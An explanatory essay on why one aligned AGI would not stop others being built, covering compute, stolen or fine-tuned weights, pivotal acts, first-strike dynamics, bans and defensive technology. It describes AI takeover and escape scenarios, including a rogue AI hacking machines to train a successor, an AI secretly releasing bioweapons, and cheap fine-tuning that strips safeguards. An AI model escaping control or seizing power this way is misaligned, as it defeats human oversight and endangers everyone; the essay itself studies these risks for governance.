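# How further AGIs could be built after an aligned one, and what limits on compute can do about it

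## Why one aligned AGI does not rule out others

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as humans across the great majority of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) means a system substantially better than humans at every task that matters strategically. An AI system is aligned if it has the goals and limits its makers intended, and much AI safety research is about how to align the first AGI. Even if this research succeeds, other people, and perhaps other AI systems, could build further AGIs, and the first one's good behaviour would not guarantee theirs.

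Researchers disagree about whether any AI system in 2026 already counts as an AGI. The argument does not depend on the answer, because it concerns what becomes possible once one exists.

### The argument in steps

*Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, a digest of an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that even if the first AGI is aligned, people or the AGI itself will be able to create more AGIs, which might not be aligned.

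1. Alignment is a property of one system. Training a model to have certain goals changes that model and no other.
2. The knowledge, chips and people that produced the system remain in the world afterwards.
3. With these, others can build a second AGI. They may want something different from it, or they may try to align it and fail.
4. A catastrophe may need only one such system.

So unless something stops the other builders, the danger outlives the first success.

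Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that aligning one system does not make us safe from AI. He holds that safety belongs to a system in a particular environment, so nobody can make a safe ASI while leaving the rest of the world as it was. He compares this to fire safety, which takes much more than safe matches. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, including takeover by a misaligned AGI, misuse of an aligned one and preventive war, and observe that these could occur long after the first AGI appears.

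Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) says that GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, are everywhere, that researchers keep publishing better algorithms, and that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. He doesn't derive either number, so neither should carry much weight. Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the most advanced systems cost exponentially more to train, so very few organisations will be able to train them. Both can be right, because the most advanced systems can get more expensive to train every year while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach, and AGI is a fixed level once somebody has reached it. Later builders will also know that AGI can be built, which the first builder did not.

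It is less certain that the later systems would differ much in their values. A rival company also wants a product that does what its customers ask, and it could copy the alignment methods along with everything else. Nielsen replies that builders disagree about what to align a system to. National militaries, many open-source groups and people who prize the search for truth would all set different limits on dangerous knowledge. He also argues that an unrestricted system is easier to build, because "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal that can be checked against the world, whereas guardrails depend on social agreement and need constant revision. That seems right about refusals to answer dangerous questions. The argument is weaker for alignment in the sense of doing what the operator wants, since a developer has little use for a system that won't.

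*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives a more formal version of the claim that one bad system may be enough. It models an AGI's incentive to seize power from humans as a quantity Δ, and suggests that where several AGIs exist, peace probably requires Δ < 0 for all of them. The paper makes this remark about a possible extension of the model, which it does not analyse. As an illustration, suppose 20 AGIs are built and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of turning catastrophic. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. But the risks may not be independent, since systems that share methods may all be sound or all be flawed together. One bad system among nineteen good ones also might not get far, although Bengio describes a case in which it could. An AI secretly develops a biological weapon and releases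 it all at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure.

### Compute, weights and the size of a training run

The physical ingredient of an AGI is compute, which means both specialised AI chips and the amount of calculation done on them. A present-day AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using a vast amount of data, until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples.

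The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Four things determine it:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × time

In practice, chips run well below their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, 10,000 chips might each have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and achieve 40 per cent of it over a 90-day run. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run comes to 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with only 1,000 such chips could reach the same total at the same efficiency in 900 days, so the first effect of a chip shortage is to delay the run.

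At inference, copies of a finished model can work in parallel without waiting for one another, so the chips that trained the model can then run a great many copies of it. Bengio expects that training a single AI as good as the best human AI researchers would yield hundreds of thousands of instances, all working without a break. The argument therefore does not need superintelligence. *AI could defeat all of us combined* points out that AIs with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber humans and control more resources.

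### Four routes to a second AGI

A second AGI could come about in four ways, with quite different requirements.

| Route | Knowledge | Weights | Compute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival developer trains its own | Full training methods and the staff to apply them | None | A complete training run, plus the experiments that lead up to it | However far the rival lags behind the leader |
| People copy or retrain an existing model | Skill in running and fine-tuning models | The finished weights, published or stolen | Enough to run the model, and a little more to retrain it | Short, once the weights are in hand |
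| People use an AGI's help to build another | The AGI supplies much of it | Access to the AGI is enough | A training run, less whatever the AGI saves through better methods | Shorter than a rival would need alone, by an unknown amount |
| A rogue or weakly aligned AI builds one | The AI's own | Its own if it can copy them, otherwise none | Chips that it has to rent, steal or misuse | Unknown, and it must escape notice throughout |

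The rival developer faces the highest costs, but theft can reduce them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) say algorithmic secrets should be guarded as well as model weights, because the loss of either lets more actors compete at the frontier.

Copying an existing model is by far the cheapest way to build another AGI. Bengio notes that using or fine-tuning a finished model is inexpensive and does not require the best or latest chips, though fine-tuning takes some technical skill. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an openly available model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. The model was far short of AGI, so the result is weak evidence of how much harm such a person could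 do, but it indicates that removing safeguards costs little once the weights are public. Weights can also spread through theft. Barnett and Scher expect that, on the current path, companies will fail to secure their advanced systems against states, and that adversaries of the United States will steal them. In all these cases, the altered copy behaves differently even though the original AGI still behaves as its makers intended.

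Help from an AGI removes a different bottleneck, the shortage of people who can do AI research. Barnett and Scher argue that spreading a model that can assist with this research is dangerous even if the model has no direct use as a weapon, because each recipient becomes another potential frontier developer and a coordinated pause becomes harder to arrange.

An AI could also act with no person in charge. Yudkowsky counts as dangerous any AI smart enough to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on whatever machines it can hack. A rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it, fits that description. A weakly aligned AI, which follows instructions in most cases but not reliably, need not be hostile and might start a training run as a means to some task, even though nobody intended it to use that method.

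A thief can also combine these routes by using a stolen AGI to develop a successor, and then needs far fewer experts than the company that trained the original.

### Whose instructions the AGI follows

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* distinguishes intent alignment, where the AI behaves as intended, from value alignment, where it acts in accordance with someone's values. An intent-aligned AGI reliably does what its operators want, whatever that is, while a value-aligned one has some commitments of its own and might refuse an operator's request.

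The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first AGIs will be built to follow instructions, because the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. Obedience also looks easier to achieve, and it lets developers correct mistakes as they go. If the prediction is right, solving alignment would not prevent people from copying an AGI or using one to build another, because an obedient AGI serves whoever commands it. It would obey a thief who stole its weights, and it would help a legitimate customer design a model with no limits at all.

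Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that deliberate misuse of AGI on a grand scale requires alignment, which they define narrowly as an AI's trying to do what its designers or users want. Nobody can carry out a plan with a machine that pursues its own goals. The danger grows with the number of people who can command an aligned system, since any one of them might turn it against everybody else. They think misaligned AGI threatens catastrophe too, and that the trade-off between the two dangers depends on the alignment technique and the circumstances. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues more strongly that solving intent alignment alone would not lower the risk of existential catastrophe enough and might even raise it, so the target should be values that a society has chosen democratically.

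An AGI that refuses to help build dangerous AI would reduce the risk, and language models already refuse some harmful requests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) predicts that the training which makes them resist harmful prompts will often make AI agents refuse malicious users too. But a request to help train a new model looks much the same whether the person plans a medical assistant or a weapon, so the AGI would have to judge purposes it cannot see. Anyone who has the weights can also try to train the refusals away. And refusals don't stop a rival developer who never asks the first AGI for help. Even an AGI with excellent, democratically chosen values could stop that developer only by interfering.

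### Nielsen's case that the danger lies in power

Nielsen's essay, based on an April 2025 talk, starts by assuming that ASI exists. He argues that debate should shift from whether ASI would escape human control to the power it confers, which is dangerous in human hands too.

The argument relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen's version holds that there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use and could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. (Bostrom's version allows for an expensive one.) Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen's candidates include an engineered virus, nuclear weapons simple enough for amateurs, and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. If a recipe exists, ASI would bring forward its discovery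 and reduce the expertise needed to follow it. Even if one aligned ASI refuses to help with that, others built or altered by people with different aims may agree to. Loss of control to a rogue ASI is therefore only one of the ways ASI could lead to catastrophe.

Nielsen argues that alignment research also speeds up AI development. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s. It later made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and that product's success helped set off a race towards ASI. In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen argues that even after alignment succeeds, other parties will build ASI too, and some of their intentions will conflict, unless a single organisation with an aligned ASI rises to "totalitarian dominance".

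Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, objected that if one system does come to dominate, its alignment is the main concern. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a means to safety, and that companies have commercial reasons to fund it anyway, so additional effort does more good in governance and defence. This reply is about where to direct additional effort, and it does not refute Byrnes's point about a dominant system.

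Nielsen thinks the strongest reply is that societies will cope as they usually have, by controlling DNA synthesis equipment, screening orders, using police and intelligence services, and asking ASI for help. He expects this to work for a while and then to fail if capabilities outgrow institutions. He compares the problem to fire, which anyone can start for free. The United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. One could equally find these figures encouraging, since societies have lived for millennia with a destructive technology that costs nothing to use. The danger depends largely on whether a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen discussed this at length with an acquaintance he respects, who had the opposite hunch, and neither could prove theirs. If such a recipe exists, a single reckless owner of an ASI may be enough to cause ruin. Otherwise,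 the spread of ASI is a very large problem of governance.

### Three views, and the questions that divide them

People who accept the argument have drawn different conclusions from it. Yudkowsky holds that the first aligned AGI must stop the rest, through what he calls a pivotal act. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt such an act, even if it is risky.

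Others hope that aligned AGIs together can hold the bad ones in check. Bengio describes a popular version of this hope, that good AIs will beat bad AIs because there are more good people, and finds many flaws in it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which lays out speakers' arguments about AI risk as chains of inference, includes a related claim by one speaker that open source and competition keep AI capabilities close to balance. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that good AGIs would stop bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence and because people may not trust their own AGIs enough to let them act.

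The third conclusion is that governments must restrict access to compute, and with it the ability to build AGI at all. Barnett and Scher want states to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI projects worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting progress before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research. Controls on chips could also limit who builds another AGI after the first.

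Which of these is most plausible depends partly on how much compute a further AGI needs. If the amount falls fast, restrictions on chips become less effective and the owners of the first AGI have less time to act. It also matters who could build one, whether only a few states and companies, anybody with an AI's help, or an AI alone. Another factor is whether authorities can find the world's chips and cut off access to them. Finally, it depends on whether defenders could stop a hostile AGI once it is running. Anyone confident that they could will see much less need for a pivotal act or a worldwide ban.

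## The view that the first aligned AGI must stop the rest

Yudkowsky wants the holders of the first aligned AGI to use it for a "pivotal act", which usually means an action that keeps anyone else from building a dangerous AGI for a long time.

The original definition of a pivotal act was broader, covering any act that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes this definition from Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky explained his ideas about alignment. Arbital treats the term as "guarded" because people are tempted to stretch it to cover any useful work on AI. In one of Arbital's examples, which involves no sabotage, a limited AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them 10,000 times faster, giving them more than 800 years to work on alignment for every month that passes outside. By contrast, Issa Rice's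 wiki, under *Pivotal act*, does not count an AI that proves mathematical theorems, since nobody has explained how that would lead to a pivotal act.

The term became common after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published a series of conversations in 2021. In the best-known example, which Issa Rice's wiki traces to one of these conversations, tiny self-replicating machines melt every GPU in the world and do nothing else.

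### Yudkowsky's case and the GPU example

*AGI Ruin* argues that there is a time limit, because as chips and algorithms improve, weaker and weaker actors, with a smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build an AGI that could destroy the world. If all the powerful actors agree to hold back, they only postpone it, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely everywhere. An aligned AGI that does harmless work and leaves other projects alone doesn't even postpone it. In Yudkowsky's example, Facebook's AI laboratory catches up and destroys the world six months later.

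He therefore asks how powerful an AI has to be before aligning it helps. A very weak system is safe but can't stop anyone. A system strong enough to stop all other builders could also kill everyone if its makers got its goals wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning actions that would stop all other builders but need only an AI too weak to be dangerous. If one existed, he argues, people could probably carry it out now without AI. They can't, because the people they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. So they need a system that can do things they could not work out for themselves, and they have to trust it on the first attempt, because other people would notice repeated failed attempts to disable the world's chips.

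Yudkowsky uses "burn all GPUs" to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act would take, and says he does not advocate it. The machines would have to hunt for chips through a very complicated environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align, and he calls the example a mild overestimate of what is required. He tests alignment proposals by asking whether the method could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He says many proposals fail, either because the resulting system would be too weak or because the method would not work on one that strong. He chose an example he didn't support partly because he thought every known pivotal act was too extreme for respectable discussion, and with this one he could tell a shocked listener that he was not proposing it.

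Other people soon noticed that melting the GPUs would not be enough, since factories could make more. The AGI's owners would have to keep preventing that for years, against governments that now regarded them as enemies. One critic concluded that any real pivotal act would turn the owners into something like a world government. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the act takes great power, but it also makes it less plausible that a limited AI, aligned for only one task, could perform it.

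An engineer in the discussion doubted that even a very intelligent AI could act fast enough. He compared the task with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers knew exactly what equipment they were attacking, yet by the estimate he cited it destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges. A pivotal act must reach every rival, including those with disconnected networks, backups kept elsewhere and spare chips in storage. If the AGI invents new machines for the purpose, people must first build them, and even standard electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in normal times. He accepted that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world, but argued that the preparations would take months or years and that competitors and governments would notice them.

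Another objection is moral, that no small group should have so much control over everyone's future. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, accepted in 2022 that a small group should not decide how the future goes. He argued that it should remove the immediate danger and then pass the larger decisions to some process that leaves room for moral progress, since he would not want today's values fixed forever any more than ancient Rome's. The aim is reasonable, but it depends on people giving up the greatest power anyone has ever held. Soares's evidence that they would is mainly the character of the alignment researchers he knows, who may not be the people in charge.

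### Herd's version

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from less pessimistic assumptions in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (August 2024). He expects developers to succeed in making AGIs that follow instructions, but he thinks the danger comes from the people who give those instructions.

Whether the first aligned AGI could stop the rest depends largely on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. Herd expects it to be fairly slow. In that case the first AGI will not be able to make nanobots that melt chips. It would have to sabotage rival projects through software and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the AGI's owners may not dare to try it. A government is more likely to try than a company, but its attempt would also carry a greater risk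 of nuclear escalation.

If nobody performs the act, more and more people acquire AGIs, and these soon become capable of recursive self-improvement, where each version helps design a better one. Any owner could then tell an AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, use the factories to become more intelligent, and develop weapons until one works. Better network security would not prevent this, because the AGI could prepare underground or even away from Earth. Herd thinks the first to attack would probably win. He cites Eli Tyre, who reaches similar conclusions from the kinds of attack AGIs would be likely to use.

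Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. In such a game, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, yet all of them would be better off if nobody attacked. Players who meet repeatedly can keep the peace by punishing whoever breaks it, but in Herd's scenario the losers never get a second round in which to do so.

The comparison is not exact, because some owners would rather live in peace than win by mass killing. These owners have no reason to attack as long as they trust the others not to attack. Herd says in his replies to comments that decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the first attacker will tend to be the worst of the owners.

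The chance of an attack therefore depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking in any year. With five owners, the chance of ten peaceful years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. With fifty, it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. Deterrence could make each attack much less likely. Herd points out that the world has survived its nuclear standoff so far, though with only nine nuclear powers. One commenter replied that more nuclear powers also mean more deterrence, since everyone else has a reason to unite against an aggressor. That works if the others can retaliate after the first strike, but Herd's scenario assumes they can't.

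### Herd's way out

Herd first hoped that a few owners with similar values might carry out a pivotal act together. He also considered a coalition of loosely cooperating AGIs that would watch everyone. He credits Steve Omohundro with the idea that encryption might let them do this without destroying privacy, but he does not know whether it is possible. After the discussion, he concluded that a handful of superintelligences controlled by different governments could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely.

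He now places his hope in the first people who talk to a superhuman AGI about world politics. Once the danger becomes vivid to them, they might:

1. declare a worldwide moratorium on developing and spreading AGI;
2. promise to share the benefits of their own AGI broadly, so that other governments have a reason to agree;
3. enforce the moratorium with that AGI, using as little force as they can;
4. have it help them solve value alignment, and then launch a superintelligence that acts on good values without waiting for orders.

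This is still a pivotal act, although several governments might perform it together and offer those who lose out something in return. It looks safer than one company's secret attack, because states that cooperate need not sabotage each other and already have legal authority over many of the world's data centres. The promise to share is a weak point, because the coalition would hold overwhelming power and other countries could not make it keep its word. The last step is also hard. The coalition would have to solve value alignment, which Herd himself considers harder than obedience, before it broke up or someone ruthless took control of it.

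### Whether the argument contradicts itself

A commenter objected that Herd's claim that a pivotal act would be difficult conflicts with his claim that the first to attack would probably win. To win for good, an attacker must prevent anyone from building a rival AGI afterwards, which is itself a pivotal act. If no such act is feasible, the attacker cannot prevent new AGIs, and one of them may displace it.

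Herd replied that a pivotal act can be difficult even if it succeeds. In a slow takeoff, it is likely to be bloody and dangerous, so decent people may put it off until it would be even bloodier. By then, the worst person with an AGI may have acted first. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve either purpose, but he worried that nobody would use them for a good pivotal act.

That answers the charge of contradiction, but the argument now depends more on people's willingness to act than on what an AGI can do. Timing may also help Herd, because the first AGI may be too weak to stop the others when it appears, and by the time an attack is feasible, several people may have AGIs that could carry one out. Yet the first owner could spend that interval improving their system in secret, just as Herd's attacker does. If self-improvement quickly widens a small lead, the first owner has a good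 chance to act before the rest, but if rivals stay close behind, nobody's attack is likely to succeed so easily. Herd's worst case requires attacks to become feasible only after AGI has spread, and then to be decisive before anyone can respond. That could happen, but it is a narrower claim than his original one.

Another commenter distinguished permanent control of the world from preventing any other AGI from taking control for the foreseeable future. The second might be much easier, because a defender needs only enough time for something better to replace the emergency measures, while an attacker who wants to rule has to hold on to power.

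### Critch's case against planning for it

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, published in April 2022, shortly before *AGI Ruin*. He worries mainly about how a laboratory is affected by spending years intending to shut down everyone else by force. He defines force as methods that violate, or threaten to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. His examples include hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending small robots to destroy their hardware, running AI-generated media campaigns against them, and threatening them until they stop.

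The effects begin with hiring, because the laboratory needs people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They will distrust neighbouring institutions, which will become less willing to work with them. As the team grows and members come and go, they will also suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they get a powerful AGI, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before somebody stops them. In a follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch argues that such people are also a risk to the chief executive who employs them, since anyone willing to attack other companies for the greater good might one day leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against their employer.

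Rivals will hear about the plan from departing staff. They will have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. Each will want to finish first and will take more risks to do so. The plan also affects governments, because it means crossing state borders. Critch expects relations between laboratories and militaries to be more dangerous if one laboratory intends to act alone. He adds that an AGI may be deceptive in ways its makers have not detected, and that it would be bad to discover this during an enormous, invasive operation.

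*Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics* models the point about racing as a simple game. Its author left the algebra to software and did not check the results carefully, but the simplest case can be worked out by hand. Two equally capable developers, A and B, each choose whether to race. If neither races, both get 0. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe worth −1 to both. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the first to build a friendly AI takes control of all further AI development, which is worth u₁ to the winner and a smaller amount, u₂, to the other.

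A developer that races alone can expect −p + (1 − p)u₁, while the other can expect −p + (1 − p)u₂. If both race and are equally likely to win, each can expect −p + (1 − p)(u₁ + u₂)/2. Take p = 0.2, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −0.8, which means that losing control to the rival is nearly as bad as catastrophe. In each cell, A's result comes first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −0.84, 0.60 |
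| A races | 0.60, −0.84 | −0.12, −0.12 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and it arises before anyone has built an AGI. The pressure to race comes from the gap between u₁ and u₂. If B races, A gains (1 − p)(u₁ − u₂)/2 by racing too, which is 0.72 here. If the winner could credibly promise to share the benefits, so that u₂ rose to 0.8, the gain would fall to 0.08. Herd similarly argues that any call for the United States to race should come with a promise to share the benefits with the whole world, because rivals who expect hostility have little choice but to race.

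The model leaves out a lot, and it assumes that racing by both developers is no riskier than racing by one and that neither can see what the other is doing in time to respond. But Critch's argument depends on rivals believing in the plan and disliking the prospect of losing, not on the exact numbers.

### Outside regulation, and the replies

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them probably will eventually. He denies that the first developers must therefore attack the rest. He argues that before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

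He does want humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't think AGI developers should be the ones planning to build them. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* develops this into the idea of a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about the change in stages. His simplified example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure, and states and companies install a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI.

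Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the global authority running the emitters would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such measures are. An engineer in the same discussion asked whether the system would fire on another country if it thought the rogue AI was there. Critch had said that the example needed far more detail and that he was not predicting success. Still, the questions show that a pivotal act requires coercion even when it is spread across many institutions. Spreading it changes who carries out the coercion and what authority they have.

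The other main reply was that governments would not act. Yudkowsky thought Critch's plan for emergency hardware destruction was obviously impossible in real life, and challenged him to first get a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, used the same comparison. The world has not banned this research, despite plenty of proposals to regulate it and plenty of alarming demonstrations. Wentworth argued that AI should be even harder to regulate, because its dangers are less obvious and there is much more money in it.

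One commenter questioned the comparison, arguing that gain-of-function research threatens individuals more than it threatens states. A convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government might alarm officials far more. Another answered that COVID-19 had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China, so a worse disease would threaten states as well. Gain-of-function research is good evidence that a frightening demonstration may not be enough, but it is only one case, and we can infer little from it about how governments would react to a direct threat to their own power.

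Wentworth also argued that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He thought the unilateral route was many times more likely to succeed, even after allowing for rivals' reactions. He did not show how he reached that estimate, and the engineer's doubts about carrying out the act count against it. Critch answered that people who assess the act by itself keep leaving out the damage done by intending it in the years beforehand.

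A third commenter suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that unexpectedly became able to stop all dangerous projects should do so. This avoids some of the trouble with hiring and fear. But the team would have to judge in a hurry, with little preparation, whether its own AGI was safe enough to trust.

### Yudkowsky's later case for a ban

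By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were publicly arguing for a treaty, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, they think current training methods will almost certainly fail to give AIs drives that stay compatible with human well-being outside training. On the book's website, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* argues against a race by well-intentioned developers, on the grounds that a superintelligence nobody can align is equally deadly whoever builds it. According to The Decoder, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that anything short of an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes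 a halt as the only acceptable answer to the risk of AI takeover.

Under a ban, states would still have to stop everyone else, but they would do it openly and before anyone has a superintelligence. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement may require military force, and even war if a country that breaks the ban chooses to escalate. They cite the June 2025 American strike on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent, and say that another eighty years without superintelligence might well be enough. This is consistent with *AGI Ruin*, which made an exception for a complete halt, but it requires governments to do what Yudkowsky doubted in 2022 that they would do. He and Soares now answer that leaders who truly understand the danger will keep to a treaty because they don't want to die.

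That answer is weaker if somebody has already aligned an AGI. The authors concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They say the real odds are nothing like that, because nobody is close to controlling a superintelligence. One aligned AGI would not prove that a superintelligence could be aligned, but it would make success look much more likely. Governments would then have a stronger motive to build their own, and fear for their survival would hold fewer of them back. On the website, *“Aligned to whom?”* advises leaders to decide first whether to rush ahead, and to leave for later what anyone should do with a safe superintelligence.

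Herd differs from MIRI mainly because he is more hopeful about alignment. In a comment on *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, he says that if alignment is very hard, people must shut AI development down or probably die, but if it is less hard, they should mostly work on alignment. Solving alignment would not stop AGI from spreading, and he has come to look to governments for help with that. In 2025 he drafted a comment on AI policy for the White House science office, posted in *Seth Herd's Shortform*. He expects officials to recognise AGI's importance to national security, and hopes that if they do so early enough, the United States might work with China to slow its spread. He thinks it less plausible that the United States could do this alone.

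*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment* draws a similar lesson. It accepts that one aligned AI is not enough and argues that, because no laboratory appears to plan a pivotal act, global regulation of hardware and data is needed instead. But a company's public silence is weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead, since Critch's argument gives it strong reason to keep such a plan quiet.

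People still disagree about whether one country could get far enough ahead. *The three filters* argues that the pressure to race will last unless everyone can know at any time that nobody is trying to build superintelligence. A critic answered that one laboratory or country might gain a decisive advantage before the others understood what was happening, and noted that Soviet spies took years to steal America's atomic secrets. Such a lead would make a pivotal act more feasible, but the country behind cannot tell whether its rival intends one, so it has reason to spy, race or strike early.

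Some recent proposals try to remove that uncertainty. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors were calling for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence slowly and disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Axios also described a deadlocked Congress and an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo said he and his co-authors thought it right to recommend the deal even if their audience was unlikely to listen.

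## The view that aligned AGIs together can hold others in check

A pivotal act and a worldwide ban both aim to stop people before they build another AGI. Some writers expect advanced AI to spread anyway, and hope that aligned systems will be numerous and well equipped enough to contain the rest. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, 2025) associates the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the shortest version of this view, that "good AI" will stop "bad AI".

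Few people want a catastrophe, so if AGI were widely available, most AGIs would have owners with a reason to prevent one. The view also appeals because nobody would have to trust a single laboratory or government. Bengio replies that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that the AGI behaves well. This objection is weaker if reliable alignment methods exist and most developers use them. His example of an AI that secretly prepares a biological weapon is harder to answer, even if most AIs are good. He says armies rarely use such weapons because they can't be sure of sparing their own side, but that risk would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humans.

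### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023. Fortune (2023) describes it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In a passage quoted by the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, Buterin complains that too many plans to save the world give a few people "extreme and opaque power". His alternative, "d/acc" (defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration), is to speed up the technologies that protect people. He is encouraged by the examples of smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, which earlier technology caused and later technology reduced. However, people had years to respond to each of those problems.

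A hostile AGI might leave much less time. Buterin (2025) addresses this problem in *My response to AI 2027*, a critique of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's worse ending, one AI takes control of the world, secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in 2030, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives this AI nearly godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are now. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps in buildings.

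Buterin guesses that better air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediately telling people they are infected by a factor of 3, and a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Measles is about as infectious as any known disease, and in a population without immunity each case causes roughly 15 more. With these defences each case would cause fewer than one, so the outbreak would die out. The factors are rough, and an AI could design something worse than measles. But Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

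He sets three conditions for this to work. Local authorities must run their own physical security, the attacker must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He expects software security to favour defenders in the end, because developers will be able to use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it. He wants people to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, as a defence against manipulation. If a crisis is short, it may be enough for politicians, officials and some company staff to have these.

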